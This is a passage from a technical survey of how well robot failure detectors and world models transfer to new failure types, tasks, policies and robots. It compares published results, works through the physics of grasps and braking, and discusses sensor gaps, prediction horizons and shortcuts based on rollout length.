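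Leaving out a failure type didn't increase the object error. For position and closing time, the error was slightly lower without the type, but the differences are below 0.2 pixels and each mixture had only one training run. The gripper error rose by 6% to 13%. Examples of a particular movement seem to help the model predict where the robot will go more than how the object will respond.

Testing on left-out failure types is weaker evidence about new failures than it seems, because the types describe how the program altered the grasp, not what happened to the object. A gripper that is too far to the left can push a cup over, and so can one that closes too early. Removing every shifted grasp from training therefore doesn't remove every example of a cup being pushed over. Many clips of altered grasps also show no failure.

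Another set of training mixtures comes closer to leaving out one kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues divided failed contacts by whether the gripper was contracted (at least partly closed) or open. They then replaced half of a dataset of successful holding with failures of one or both kinds. Each mixture had 1,536 segments, and each model trained for 600 steps. The numbers are object errors in pixels, measured on 200 clips per column.

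| Training data | Contracted-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 |
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| Holding and contracted | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Holding and open | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Holding and both | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

Training only on successful holding made the model worse at predicting contracted-gripper failures than it had been before this training. Adding open-gripper failures reduced this error by 0.96 pixels, about 40% of the 2.30-pixel reduction from adding contracted-gripper failures themselves.

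Unexpectedly, training on contracted-gripper failures reduced the pixel error on open-gripper failures more than training on open-gripper failures did, by 0.94 pixels compared with 0.50. PSNR, which compares the whole image, gives the opposite ranking. On open-gripper clips, it was 25.12 decibels with open-gripper training data and 24.72 with contracted-gripper data.

Zhao and colleagues' definitions of the two kinds may explain part of this. They label each segment, which lasts about a second, by the gripper's state in the final frame, and count the gripper as contracted if it is more than a quarter closed. A segment in which an open gripper touches a cup, pushes it and then starts closing could therefore be labelled contracted. If many segments are like this, the "contracted" data include a good deal of open-gripper contact, which was then never fully left out of training.

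### New objects and other meanings of "unseen"

The full version of WorldReforge also reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error on new objects, from 9.86 to 6.41 pixels across 416 clips of nine objects absent from post-training. On familiar objects, the error fell from 8.65 to 6.57. The final errors are nearly the same, so what the model learned isn't limited to the objects it trained on. But the training data included the same kinds of altered grasp, so this doesn't test new failure types.

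The test also measures how well the model predicts motion, not how well it detects failure. Suppose a robot misses a cup by a few millimetres and the cup stays still. A prediction that shows the cup sliding six pixels along the table gets the motion wrong but still shows a failed grasp. A prediction that shows the cup rising six pixels with the gripper has the same motion error but shows a successful grasp. Many clips also end before the outcome is clear. To measure failure detection, someone would have to judge whether each predicted video shows success or failure and compare that with what happened in the simulator.

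*FailSafe* (2025) reports a similar result for a vision-language model that helps a VLA correct its mistakes. With two objects the model had not trained on, a sphere and a charger, improvement averaged 17.4% across three tasks. The paper attributes this to patterns that failures share across tasks. That may be right, but testing on new objects doesn't show which patterns the model learned or whether they apply to a type of failure it has never seen.

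In WorldGuide, Liu and colleagues tested a classifier on a period of time left out of training, but with the same kinds of failure. They trained it on the 7.5 seconds before each annotated error and on the late stages of successes, then tested it on the period after the error. AUROC was 0.74 with the first-stage world model and 0.85 after the second stage, so the signs of failure before an error are still recognisable afterwards.

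### Does transfer follow shared contact physics?

One plausible hypothesis is that a model can predict an unfamiliar failure if the contact between gripper and object resembles contact in its training data. A model that has learned that a cup falls when the fingers stop pressing on it should predict drops caused by both weak grips and premature releases. It would be less likely to predict correctly what happens when the wrist tilts.

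CureWM's results mostly fit the hypothesis. The two types that transferred both involve fingers that don't hold the object, and no other type in the training data resembles a wrist tilt. Carry slips should transfer as well, since they also involve losing an object from the gripper, but seven failures are too few to tell. The contact oscillation result can't be used to test the hypothesis because the model didn't learn that failure type from examples.

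But the model may have learned that unusual gripper commands tend to end in failure, without learning anything about contact. This simpler explanation fits the results equally well, because weak grips and premature releases both change the command to the gripper, whereas a tilt changes the command to the wrist.

WorldReforge's results are harder to explain. Leaving rotation out of its training data didn't increase the object error on rotated grasps, even though the wrist tilts needed their own examples. One possible reason is that most of WorldReforge's rotations are about the vertical axis, so a cup often stays between the fingers, while a tilted wrist may not reach it properly. The two studies also measure different things, since predicting where an object moves in the next second doesn't require knowing whether the task will succeed. Shared physics also doesn't explain why contracted-gripper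 failures were more useful than open-gripper failures for predicting open-gripper contact.

Detectors trained only on normal runs provide another check, because every failure type is new to them. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) reports results by failure type for one such detector, which is not a world model. In a cabling task, AUROC was above 0.98 for misaligned and incorrect plugs, which both change the contact forces, but only 0.78 when the robot had the wrong target position. This gap may mean that contact matters, but results for missing parts were mixed. AUROC was above 0.99 for a missing plug and 0.52, about chance, for a missing screw in another task. The paper attributes several poor results in a polishing task to forces that vary a lot in normal runs compared with the change caused by the failure. Whether a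 failure stands out from normal variation may matter as much as whether it involves contact.

An experiment could test whether a model has learned something about how objects are held or only about the command to open the gripper. A robot can drop a cup by opening its gripper or by jerking its arm until the cup slips out. The model would be trained only on the first kind of drop and tested on the second. Predicting the second kind, while still recognising harmless jerks as harmless, would show that it had learned something about how objects are held, whereas lowering its values only when the gripper opens would show that it had learned about the command.

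## Testing on new tasks, policies and robots

A failure detector trained on one arm picking up cups may later have to monitor the same arm opening drawers, another policy picking up cups, or a different arm. If a study changes the task, the policy and the robot at once and the detector fails, nobody can tell which change caused it.

It also matters which component the change is new to, and whether engineers retrained the detector afterwards. A task can be new to the detector even if the policy was trained on it.

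### New tasks for the detector

*SAFE* estimates risk from a VLA's internal features, and its tests change only the task. Gu and colleagues held out three of LIBERO's ten long tasks and one of the four tasks for each robot in SimplerEnv. They trained the detector on the remaining tasks and repeated the process for three random splits. The table gives the AUROC for new rollouts of the training tasks and for the held-out tasks.

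| Policy and benchmark | LSTM, training tasks | LSTM, held-out tasks | MLP, training tasks | MLP, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The average loss is small, but it varies a lot by policy. It is about 0.1 for π0-FAST and zero for OpenVLA. One likely reason is that a detector can learn which training tasks usually fail, which helps much more with π0-FAST. In rollouts that Zhang and colleagues collected on the same ten tasks, scoring each rollout by its task's failure rate would give an AUROC of 0.86 for π0-FAST but only 0.64 for OpenVLA, whose success rates vary less between tasks. This shortcut doesn't work on tasks the detector has never seen, and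 losing it would reduce performance more for π0-FAST.

Detectors seem to retain some ability to detect failures on new tasks because policies fail in similar ways across tasks. Gu and colleagues plotted the policies' features in two dimensions and found that when π0 or π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its features move into the same region whichever task it is doing. For π0-FAST, this usually means that its actions have become unstable and the arm has moved into an odd position, out of the camera's view. A flailing arm looks much the same beside a stove as beside a basket, so a detector can recognise it without knowing the task. It would be harder to recognise a failure that depends on the task, such as placing a cup neatly on the wrong plate.

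The results on a real Franka arm were worse. Gu and colleagues ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and held out three at a time. No detector they tried exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the held-out tasks. Each task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so a detector could not predict failure from the task alone. The features of successes and failures also overlapped when plotted. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse and that failures on them had less in common.

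A difference in the policies' training may also have contributed. In the LIBERO tests, the policies had trained on that benchmark, so the held-out tasks were new only to the detector. The policy on the real arm had trained on the general DROID dataset and received no demonstrations of the 13 tasks. If a policy's features are less orderly on tasks it hasn't practised, a detector that depends on them will be less accurate on the tasks where the policy is most likely to fail.

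### Predicting failure from actions alone

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, tried to make a detector less dependent on the task by giving it almost no information about the scene. ActProbe has no world model and receives no images. A small LSTM computes a risk score from three inputs: how much the policy's new plan differs from its previous plan where the two overlap, the overall size of the planned actions, and the share of the time limit that has passed. A numerical encoding of the task instruction sets the LSTM's starting state, so a large movement can count as normal for one task and suspicious for another.

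Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE in four combinations of policy and simulator that had held-out tasks, using only scores from the first quarter of each rollout. On training tasks, the average AUROC was 0.76 for ActProbe and 0.77 for SAFE's MLP version. On held-out tasks, it was 0.74 for ActProbe and 0.65 for SAFE. Leaving out the scene therefore made almost no difference on training tasks and improved failure prediction on held-out ones.

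The early scores are more convincing than those over whole rollouts. ActProbe's whole-rollout AUROC on held-out tasks was between 0.88 and 0.99, but one of its inputs measures elapsed time, and a rollout's length can reveal its outcome.

In another test, Huang and colleagues divided the RoboCasa kitchen tasks into five categories, trained ActProbe on one category and tested it on unseen tasks from the others. For every target category, the best training category was picking and placing, turning appliances on and off, or opening doors and drawers, and never coffee-making or closing tasks. They attribute this to the more varied movements in the first three categories, which expose the detector to more kinds of failure.

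The amount of data may matter too. Detection on tasks from all five categories tended to improve as pick-and-place tasks were added one at a time, with 50 rollouts each, and the average AUROC with the full set was 0.86. Because each new task also added rollouts, this experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity, so an engineer with a fixed budget can't use it to choose between 50 rollouts each of eight tasks and 400 rollouts of one.

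ActProbe also depends on an accurate description of the new task. Averaged over the five categories, its AUROC was 0.77 with the correct instruction and 0.75 with the instruction for another task in the same category. With an instruction from a different category, it fell to 0.57, below the 0.67 of a version trained without instructions. For coffee tasks, the wrong instruction gave 0.40, meaning failures tended to score lower than successes. The detector will probably still work if an operator uses different words to request a task similar to one in its training, such as opening a drawer. But on a task unlike any in its training, it could do worse than a version trained without instructions, because its scores may reflect patterns from the wrong kind of task.

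### Failures from other tasks in a world model

CureWM tests whether training a world model on failures in some tasks makes it better at predicting failures in others. Xu and colleagues made altered replays only from LIBERO-Goal, where the robot pursues different goals with the same objects. They tested the model on three other parts of the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO-Spatial rearranges the objects, LIBERO-Object changes them, and LIBERO-10 has longer and more varied tasks. The table also includes the RoboCasa results for opening drawers and closing doors after 5,000 training steps.

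| Test tasks | Replays from these tasks in training? | AUROC without replays | AUROC with replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Yes | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | No | 0.522 | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | No | 0.466 | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | No | 0.479 | Near chance |
| Drawers and doors | No, grasping only | 0.634 | 0.674 |
| Drawers and doors | Yes | 0.634 | 0.839 |

On the rearranged and changed objects, the gain is a little under half of that on LIBERO-Goal. This is a real improvement from chance, but with an AUROC of 0.587, the model ranks a random failure above a random success only 59% of the time. The replays hardly help on the long tasks.

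The network already performs LIBERO-10's tasks reliably, so they were new only in that it hadn't been trained on altered replays of them. It still couldn't apply what it had learned about failure on other tasks. This may be because it already gives nearly every action on these long tasks a low value, which leaves little room to lower the value further when the risk increases.

The kitchen results suggest that training on related failures helps much more than training on unrelated ones. Replays of grasping raised the AUROC on drawers and doors by 0.040. Adding replays of drawers and doors brought the total gain to 0.205, so grasping alone provided about a fifth of it. Training on slipping cups may do little to help a model predict that a drawer will stick because the robot pulls at an angle.

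Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on failures with a cup would carry over to a cube on the real Franka arm. The results don't establish that it does, so the strong result with the cup is evidence about only one object and one task.

### Judges outside their training environments

Vision-language models that judge recorded attempts face a larger change when they move from simulated to real recordings, because the task, robot, camera and image style can all differ. Training Guardian only on simulated failures barely changed its accuracy on two real-world benchmarks and lowered it on a third.

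AHA, trained on failures from the RLBench simulator, outperforms general-purpose models on failures from other sources. This doesn't show that the failure training itself transferred, because a fine-tuned judge can beat another company's model by starting from a good model or knowing the expected answer format. Testing for transfer requires comparing the judge with its own base model, as in the Guardian results. In FailBench, all five fine-tuned detectors did worse than their base models. Both kinds of test also measure recognition of failures rather than prediction.

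### A new policy on the same robot

Foresight should be able to monitor a new policy without retraining, because it needs only camera images and proposed actions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one policy's rollouts and evaluated it on another's. Three of the policies ran on the same small ReactorX arm: the VLAs π0.5 and SmolVLA, and ACT, an imitation-learning policy that is not a VLA. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector trained on the test policy's own rollouts.

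| Training policy | Test policy | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | AUROC if trained on the test policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| π0-FAST | OpenVLA (LIBERO-Long) | 0.64 | 0.90 | Not reported |

Training on π0.5 works as well for ACT as training on ACT itself. In the opposite direction, the detector is barely better than chance.

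Zhang and colleagues suggest that recovery behaviour is responsible, as in the earlier example of the toy lion and the banana. ACT tends to fail the task after missing the lion, so a detector trained on it learns to treat reaching for the banana without the lion as a sign of failure. It may then raise an alarm when π0.5 takes the banana first and comes back for the lion. A detector trained on π0.5 has examples of both recovery and failure after a miss, so it should be less likely to treat a miss as final.

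This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Zhang and colleagues say that SmolVLA, like ACT, may fail after missing the lion. If training on recoveries were enough, a detector trained on π0.5 should do well on SmolVLA too, but its AUROC is only 0.67. ACT seems easy to monitor whatever the detector was trained on, since all three training sources give an AUROC of at least 0.92.

Differences between tasks offer another explanation. ACT succeeded in about half of its attempts at two tasks but only 8% of its attempts at the third, which involved a lego box. A detector that only gave this task a higher risk than the other two would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on ACT. The same rule would score about 0.52 on π0.5, whose success rates on its three tasks were all between 18% and 22%. A detector trained on ACT could have learned this rule, which would be useless on π0.5. The lego task also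 differed between the two policies. ACT had to pick up a box, while π0.5 had to put a lego block and a cleaner into a basket, so one of the three tasks changed along with the policy.

Each AUROC also compares failures with only a few successes, since π0.5 succeeded in about 23 of its 120 rollouts. A more direct test would be to mark which successful rollouts include a recovery and count the false alarms in them. If the alarms cluster where the robot misses the lion and tries again, the explanation is right, but if they are spread evenly, they have another cause.

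On LIBERO, Foresight has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.64. A detector that compares each rollout's highest score with one fixed threshold can't reach that accuracy with an AUROC below 0.80. Foresight's accuracy must therefore depend on how its threshold changes over time, which may exploit the difference in length between successful and failed rollouts on LIBERO. The AUROC is the safer guide to how much transferred, and it suggests a modest amount. For comparison, scoring each OpenVLA rollout by π0-FAST's failure rate on that task would give an AUROC of 0.55.

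Huang and colleagues also trained ActProbe on the policy GR00T in RoboCasa and tested it, without retraining, on the policy π0.5 in the same simulator. In the first quarter of each rollout, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70 across six task categories. They conclude that the signals of failure don't depend on the policy. That seems too strong for the categories near 0.58, although the best category comes close to the 0.74 that ActProbe reaches on new tasks when trained on π0.5 itself.

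Part of the loss could come from how policies format their plans. ActProbe measures the size of a whole chunk of actions as

$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \lVert a_{t+i|t} \rVert^2},$$

where $a_{t+i|t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for $i$ steps later and $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk. If every action has size 1, a policy that plans 16 actions at a time gets a value of 4, while one that plans 64 gets a value of 8. The second policy's movements are no larger, but a detector trained on the first would treat them as twice as large. Dividing by $\sqrt{H}$ would fix this particular problem.

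SAFE has a more basic difficulty with new policies, because a feature that signals failure in one network may mean something else in another, or not exist. In the SimplerEnv tests, the π0 reproduction had separate versions for the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. Their internal features differed, so Gu and colleagues had to train a detector for each.

### A new robot without retraining

Zhang and colleagues trained a new predictor to test Foresight on a Franka arm, so its AUROC of 0.89 there doesn't measure transfer between robots. The original predictor couldn't have taken the Franka arm's actions as input, because they have 10 numbers, compared with 7 for ACT and π0.5 on the ReactorX arm.

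*FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) moved a component without retraining it. It pairs a VLA with a supervisor, a vision-language model that checks the scene when the gripper is about to open or close. For example, the system prompts the supervisor with the question of whether the robot should close its gripper in the next step, and the supervisor outputs yes, or no with a correction such as "Move left. Small." The system converts the correction into a movement and adds it to the planned action.

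Most of the supervisor's training data comes from successful recordings. Yang and colleagues take the frames just before a gripper opens or closes, compute the difference between the current action and the action when the gripper moves, and describe this difference in words. A frame from shortly before a good grasp becomes an example of a grasp that would be premature, although no robot failed.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the supervisor only on Google Robot data and used it on a simulated WidowX arm. They report competitive success rates on all the tasks and attribute them to the use of words. Words like "left" and "small" mean roughly the same thing for both arms, while a list of joint movements would not.

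However, the test measures how often the robot completes its task, and the robot completes many tasks without a supervisor. In a separate test on the WidowX, the policy alone put a spoon on a towel in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 79.2% for the full system. It put an eggplant in a basket in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 75.0% for the full system. Each task had 24 attempts, so the full system had two more successes with the spoon and one more with the eggplant. A transferred supervisor that approved every action would therefore still appear competitive. To show that failure prediction transferred, Yang and colleagues would need to report how often the Google Robot supervisor was right on the WidowX. They do report the supervisor's accuracy on three robots, but in a different experiment that used training data made for those robots.

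Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a detector on a new robot. They trained ActProbe on GR00T's rollouts with a simulated arm, then applied it to the same policy on a real Unitree G1-D humanoid without changing the detector or its alarm threshold. The humanoid had to pick up a yellow pear in 12 trials and a milk carton in another 12. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one.

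| Detector | Pear, correct trials | Carton, correct trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 24 |
| SAFE, MLP | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 24 |
| STAC-Single | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 24 |

STAC-Single, like one of ActProbe's inputs, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. ActProbe is clearly ahead of the other two, and Huang and colleagues present the result as successful transfer, but 11 of 24 is a low score. Always raising the alarm would be correct in every failed trial, and never raising it would be correct in every successful one, so one of these two rules must be right in at least 12 trials.

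ActProbe may have done better than its 11 correct trials suggest. The policy had trained in simulation with a different arm, so it could easily have failed in most of the trials, in which case ActProbe caught around half of the failures. Huang and colleagues don't give the number of successful trials, so it's impossible to tell. STAC-Single was right once and wrong 23 times. A detector that raises alarms at random should be right about half the time, so this result suggests that STAC-Single's threshold no longer fitted. It may have stayed silent throughout a series of failures, for example. Recalibrating the threshold on a few successful runs of the humanoid would be an easy way to find out how much of the problem was due to the threshold.

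This test changed the robot, the tasks and the objects, and replaced simulated images with real ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the pear and the dish and change only the arm.

### Drawing the actions instead of numbering them

DreamTrue uses pictures to give different robots' actions a common format. Li and colleagues use a 3D model of the robot to draw where its arm would be at each step of the planned motion, as seen from each camera. The world model receives these drawings, which show the arm's depth and outline, instead of the robot's numerical action commands. The brightness of the background shows how far the gripper is open, and another input gives each camera's viewing direction. This format lets one network learn from five types of robot arm.

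If the arm were drawn in the wrong place, the model would learn the wrong relation between action and video, so Li and colleagues correct the camera positions in existing datasets by matching drawings of the robot to its appearance in the recordings. Adding a new robot requires its 3D model and a well-aligned camera, but may not require a new way to encode its actions.

Li and colleagues also consider a WidowX250 arm that DreamTrue did not train on. Their standard measures are how closely the predicted arm follows the commands, how similar the images are to a recording and how often people find visible defects. Results on the AgiBot robot suggest that the first measure, how closely the arm follows commands, reveals little about failures. Reinforcement learning removed most of the interaction defects, but the score for following altered actions rose only from 0.87 to 0.88. A model can therefore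 move an unfamiliar arm almost perfectly and still wrongly show a cup rising after the gripper has missed it.

DreamTrue's only comparison with known successes and failures used RoboTwin, which was part of its training data, so the comparison did not test failure prediction on a new arm.

### What robots can share

Each method described here shares different information between robots and leaves something out. DreamTrue's drawings show where a gripper will be and how far it will open, but not how hard it will squeeze or whether its fingers are rubber or metal. Two grippers with the same outline can follow the same path to the same cup, and one may hold it while the other lets it slip. FPC-VLA's words describe a direction and a rough distance but not a force. ActProbe's numbers describe the policy's behaviour but not the cup.

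Some knowledge should carry over to a new robot. With any robot, the cup stays on the table if no finger touches it. But whether a particular grasp touches and holds the cup depends on the gripper. A cup 7 centimetres wide fits in a gripper that opens to 8 centimetres but not in one that opens to 5. A model that learned "centre the gripper and close" on the wider gripper would wrongly predict success on the narrower one. It could predict the failure only if it also received the gripper's opening width as an input and had learned from several robots how this width affects grasping.

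Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose to share the prediction of what will happen but to keep safety limits separate for each robot. Their shared world model receives a short numerical description of the robot along with its actions, and estimates the progress and risk of several proposed actions. A fixed set of rules for that robot then removes any action that breaks its limits. If $J_k$ is the learned score of action $a^{(k)}$, where lower is better, and $C$ is 1 for an action that the rules allow on robot $e$, the system chooses

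$$k^\star = \arg\min_k J_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(a^{(k)}, e) = 1.$$

The learned score can reorder the permitted actions but can never make a forbidden one available. If the rules forbid every action, the robot stops safely and then, if necessary, tries to back up, plan again or call a person.

Zhong and colleagues list stopping distance, the space the robot takes up, joint limits and the steepest slope it can handle as properties that must not be shared between robots. For example, a robot that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres, while a heavier one that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre. If a model had learned from the first robot that a gap of 50 centimetres in front of a wall is safe, the second would hit the wall at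 about 0.7 metres per second.

The rules depend on accurate information, and Zhong and colleagues note that an unexpected load or a blind spot in the sensors would invalidate them. Rules about joints and distances also won't prevent a dropped cup, because an arm can drop one without exceeding any of its limits. The division protects the robot and its surroundings from wrong predictions, but the success of the task still depends on the shared model.

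The proposal also has not shown that sharing across robots works. Zhong and colleagues tested the complete system only on LIBERO-Long in simulation. Over 600 episodes, it succeeded 7 percentage points more often than a version with only the fixed rules. The proportion of collisions it failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Its 3-point advantage over a version that only reranks actions could easily be due to chance. These results support combining learned predictions with fixed rules on that benchmark. A test of sharing would train the world model on some robots and measure how many collisions it fails to predict on another.

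### Results by type of change

The table lists the main tests. "Retrained" refers to whatever makes the failure prediction, even if the policy also changed.

| Method | What changed | Retrained? | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (MLP), simulation | Task | No | Failure detection | AUROC 0.78, compared with 0.81 on training tasks |
| SAFE, real Franka | Task | No | Failure detection | AUROC at most 0.64 |
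| ActProbe, simulation | Task | No | Early failure detection | AUROC 0.74, compared with 0.76 on training tasks |
| CureWM, LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object | Task | Only on failures from other tasks | Failure prediction | AUROC up from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59 |
| CureWM, LIBERO-10 | Task | Only on failures from other tasks | Failure prediction | Near chance |
| CureWM, drawers and doors | Task | Yes, with related replays | Failure prediction | AUROC up from 0.63 to 0.84 |
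| Guardian, simulated training data only | Task, robot and image style | No | Judging recorded attempts | Little change on two benchmarks, worse on a third |
| Foresight, π0.5 to ACT | Policy and one of three tasks | No | Failure detection | AUROC 0.94 |
| Foresight, ACT to π0.5 | Policy and one of three tasks | No | Failure detection | AUROC 0.56 |
| ActProbe, GR00T to π0.5 | Policy | No | Early failure detection | AUROC 0.58 to 0.70 |
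| FPC-VLA, Google Robot to WidowX | Robot | No | Task success | Competitive, but the supervisor's contribution is unclear |
| Foresight, Franka | Robot, policy and task | Yes | Failure detection | AUROC 0.89, with no test of transfer |
| ActProbe, Unitree humanoid | Robot, task and simulation to reality | No | Correct alarms and silences | 11 of 24 trials |
| DreamTrue, WidowX250 | Robot | No | Video prediction | No evidence about failure prediction |

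## Why warnings fail on new failures

The tests on new failure types, tasks, policies and robots often show that warnings get worse, but rarely show why. A detector may miss a dropped cup because no sensor registered the weak grip, or because the prediction ended before the drop. It may have learned to recognise something that tends to accompany failure rather than cause it, or the world model may not have been trained on anything similar. Recording more failures would fix only some of these problems.

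The causes can also combine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot loses track of the obstacle, its model may predict a clear path, its planner may choose that path, and a delay may leave too little time to stop. The collision alone doesn't show which of these steps to fix.

### Failures that the sensors don't register

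If a success and a failure produce the same sensor readings, no detector can tell them apart, however many failures it trains on. For example, a robot's joint sensors may give nearly the same readings whether a peg is inside a socket or resting on its rim.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied failures that a robot had logged as successes. In a simulator, a script controlled two ALOHA arms that tried either to pass a cube from one to the other or to put a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. The robot logged an attempt as a success if it passed a simple check of the arms' own readings, and the simulator's record of the object's position showed whether it had actually succeeded. Of 500 logged successes on each task, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions were failures.

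Bedi trained one detector on 39 statistics of the joints' speeds and another on the object's horizontal position, vertical position and pixel area in the final camera image. The table shows the results on 150 held-out attempts per task.

| Task | Signal | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97.2% | 2.5% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 98.6% | 1.3% |
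| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 93.8% | 1.0% |

The camera made most of the hidden peg failures detectable. Adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference. In the cabling task, however, a detector easily identified misaligned plugs, which change the contact forces. The most useful sensor therefore depends on the task.

The joint results are probably too good, because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average speed measure was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference is about as large as the spread within each group. If sensor noise added a spread of 0.01, the AUROC of this one measure would fall from about 0.76 to 0.53 (assuming normal distributions). The peg results also depend on the script, which steers towards the peg's true position, so the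 joint speeds partly reflect the peg's movement rather than the failed insertion.

The final image can be used to correct a wrong label in a training set, but it comes too late for a warning. A warning requires a signal that differs between failing and successful attempts before the failure happens, such as grip force or a close view of the gap between finger and cup. Cameras can miss such details. *FailBench* links the errors of thirteen failure detectors to the visual evidence needed to distinguish physical contact from coarse motion.

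If a detector gives failures and successes similar scores even after training on many examples of the same failure, that suggests a sensor problem. To check, an engineer can train a simple classifier directly on all the recorded signals, then add one new sensor and train it again. If the classifier is accurate only with the new sensor, the original sensors were missing information needed to distinguish failures from successes. If it was already accurate without the new sensor, the world model or the detector lost information that the original sensors had supplied.

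Contact oscillation in CureWM is a candidate for this test because AUROC stayed near 0.5, or chance level, after training on 32 such failures. But AUROC may also have stayed low because the prediction ended too soon to show the consequences of these failures.

### Failures after the prediction ends

As noted earlier, a correct prediction gives no warning if it ends before the failure. Suppose a world model predicts 16 frames at 10 frames per second, and a robot grips a 300-gram cup too weakly. Each finger presses with 3 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, so friction can support at most

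$$2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 3.0 \text{ newtons}.$$

Lifting a mass $m$ with upward acceleration $a$ takes a force of $m(g+a)$, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. The robot first accelerates the cup at 0.1 metres per second squared, which takes 2.97 newtons, so the cup stays in the gripper. At frame 40 the acceleration rises to 0.5 metres per second squared, which takes 3.09 newtons, and the cup slips.

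The model's first prediction covers frames 1 to 16, and the second runs to frame 32. Both correctly show the cup in the gripper. Only the third prediction shows the slip, and it comes 0.8 seconds before the slip happens. By then the cup is in the air, so it is too late for the robot to tighten its grip while the cup is still on the table.

A success value can help because it estimates what will happen after the last predicted frame. In CureWM's simulated tests, the model predicts the result of 16 actions, starting just before the first altered one, and then estimates the value. The weak grips came from altered gripper commands, which the model receives as input, so it could learn that a weak command often leads to failure, even if the drop comes later. It couldn't do this if the grip were weak because of a worn finger pad that looked normal to the camera.

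Predicting further ahead instead is difficult because the policy usually hasn't chosen the later actions yet, so it has to run inside the world model. Errors also accumulate because the model generates each new chunk of video from frames it generated itself. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) explains that models of this kind train on clean recorded frames, so they never learn to continue from frames that contain their own errors.

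Suppose each chunk adds an error $e$ to the predicted distance between finger and cup, and multiplies the existing error by $c$. After $n$ chunks, the error is

$$E_n = e\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{n-1}).$$

If $e$ is 1 millimetre and $c$ is 1, the error is 3 millimetres after three chunks and 10 after ten. If $c$ is 1.5, it is 4.75 millimetres after three chunks and 113 after ten. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a bound for the milder case, in which the difference between predicted and real returns grows in proportion to both the one-step error and the rollout length.

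Contact makes the problem worse, because an error of a millimetre can determine whether a finger touches the cup. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes long predictions as brittle in contact-heavy tasks and concludes that no existing method eliminates accumulated error. Short tests can also hide differences between models. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) tests predictions of 8 to 64 frames and finds that its new method has only a small advantage at first, which grows as the predictions get longer.

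An engineer can test whether the horizon caused a missed warning by restarting the prediction from the real image at frame 32, using the same actions. If the model now shows the cup slipping, it can predict the failure once the slip falls within its horizon. If it still shows the cup in the gripper, a longer horizon won't help. The engineer can also run the model from frame 0 to frame 48 on its own output. If this longer run misses the slip but the restarted prediction shows it, accumulated error is the likely cause.

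Comparisons across horizons should keep the type of movement the same. *WorldCycle* (2026) uses matched trajectories of 125, 253 and 381 frames, so the task stays the same as the tests get longer.

### Detectors that learn how long an attempt lasts

A detector may rely on a cue that accompanies failure in its training data but not elsewhere, such as elapsed time, which is easy to miss. All 238 policy failures that Xu and colleagues collected on LIBERO-Goal ran to the 300-step limit. They don't report a detector that used duration, but one trained on these failures and on shorter successes could do very well by simply raising its risk score over time. It would then warn of a new failure only when the robot was taking longer than usual.

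CureWM's main test avoids this problem, because it compares successful and failing actions from the same image at the same moment.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how much rollout duration can distort results. On LIBERO-Spatial, their policy planned a median of 13 times in successful rollouts and 28 times in failed ones, and the number of planning steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. A detector that uses the highest score in each rollout can beat chance even with random scores, because longer rollouts have more scores. The highest of 28 random scores exceeds the highest of 13 with probability 28/41, which gives an AUROC of 0.68.

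They then scored four signals, each of which measures how much the policy's planned actions change under a different condition. They scored the signals over whole rollouts and over only the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached.

| What changes | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
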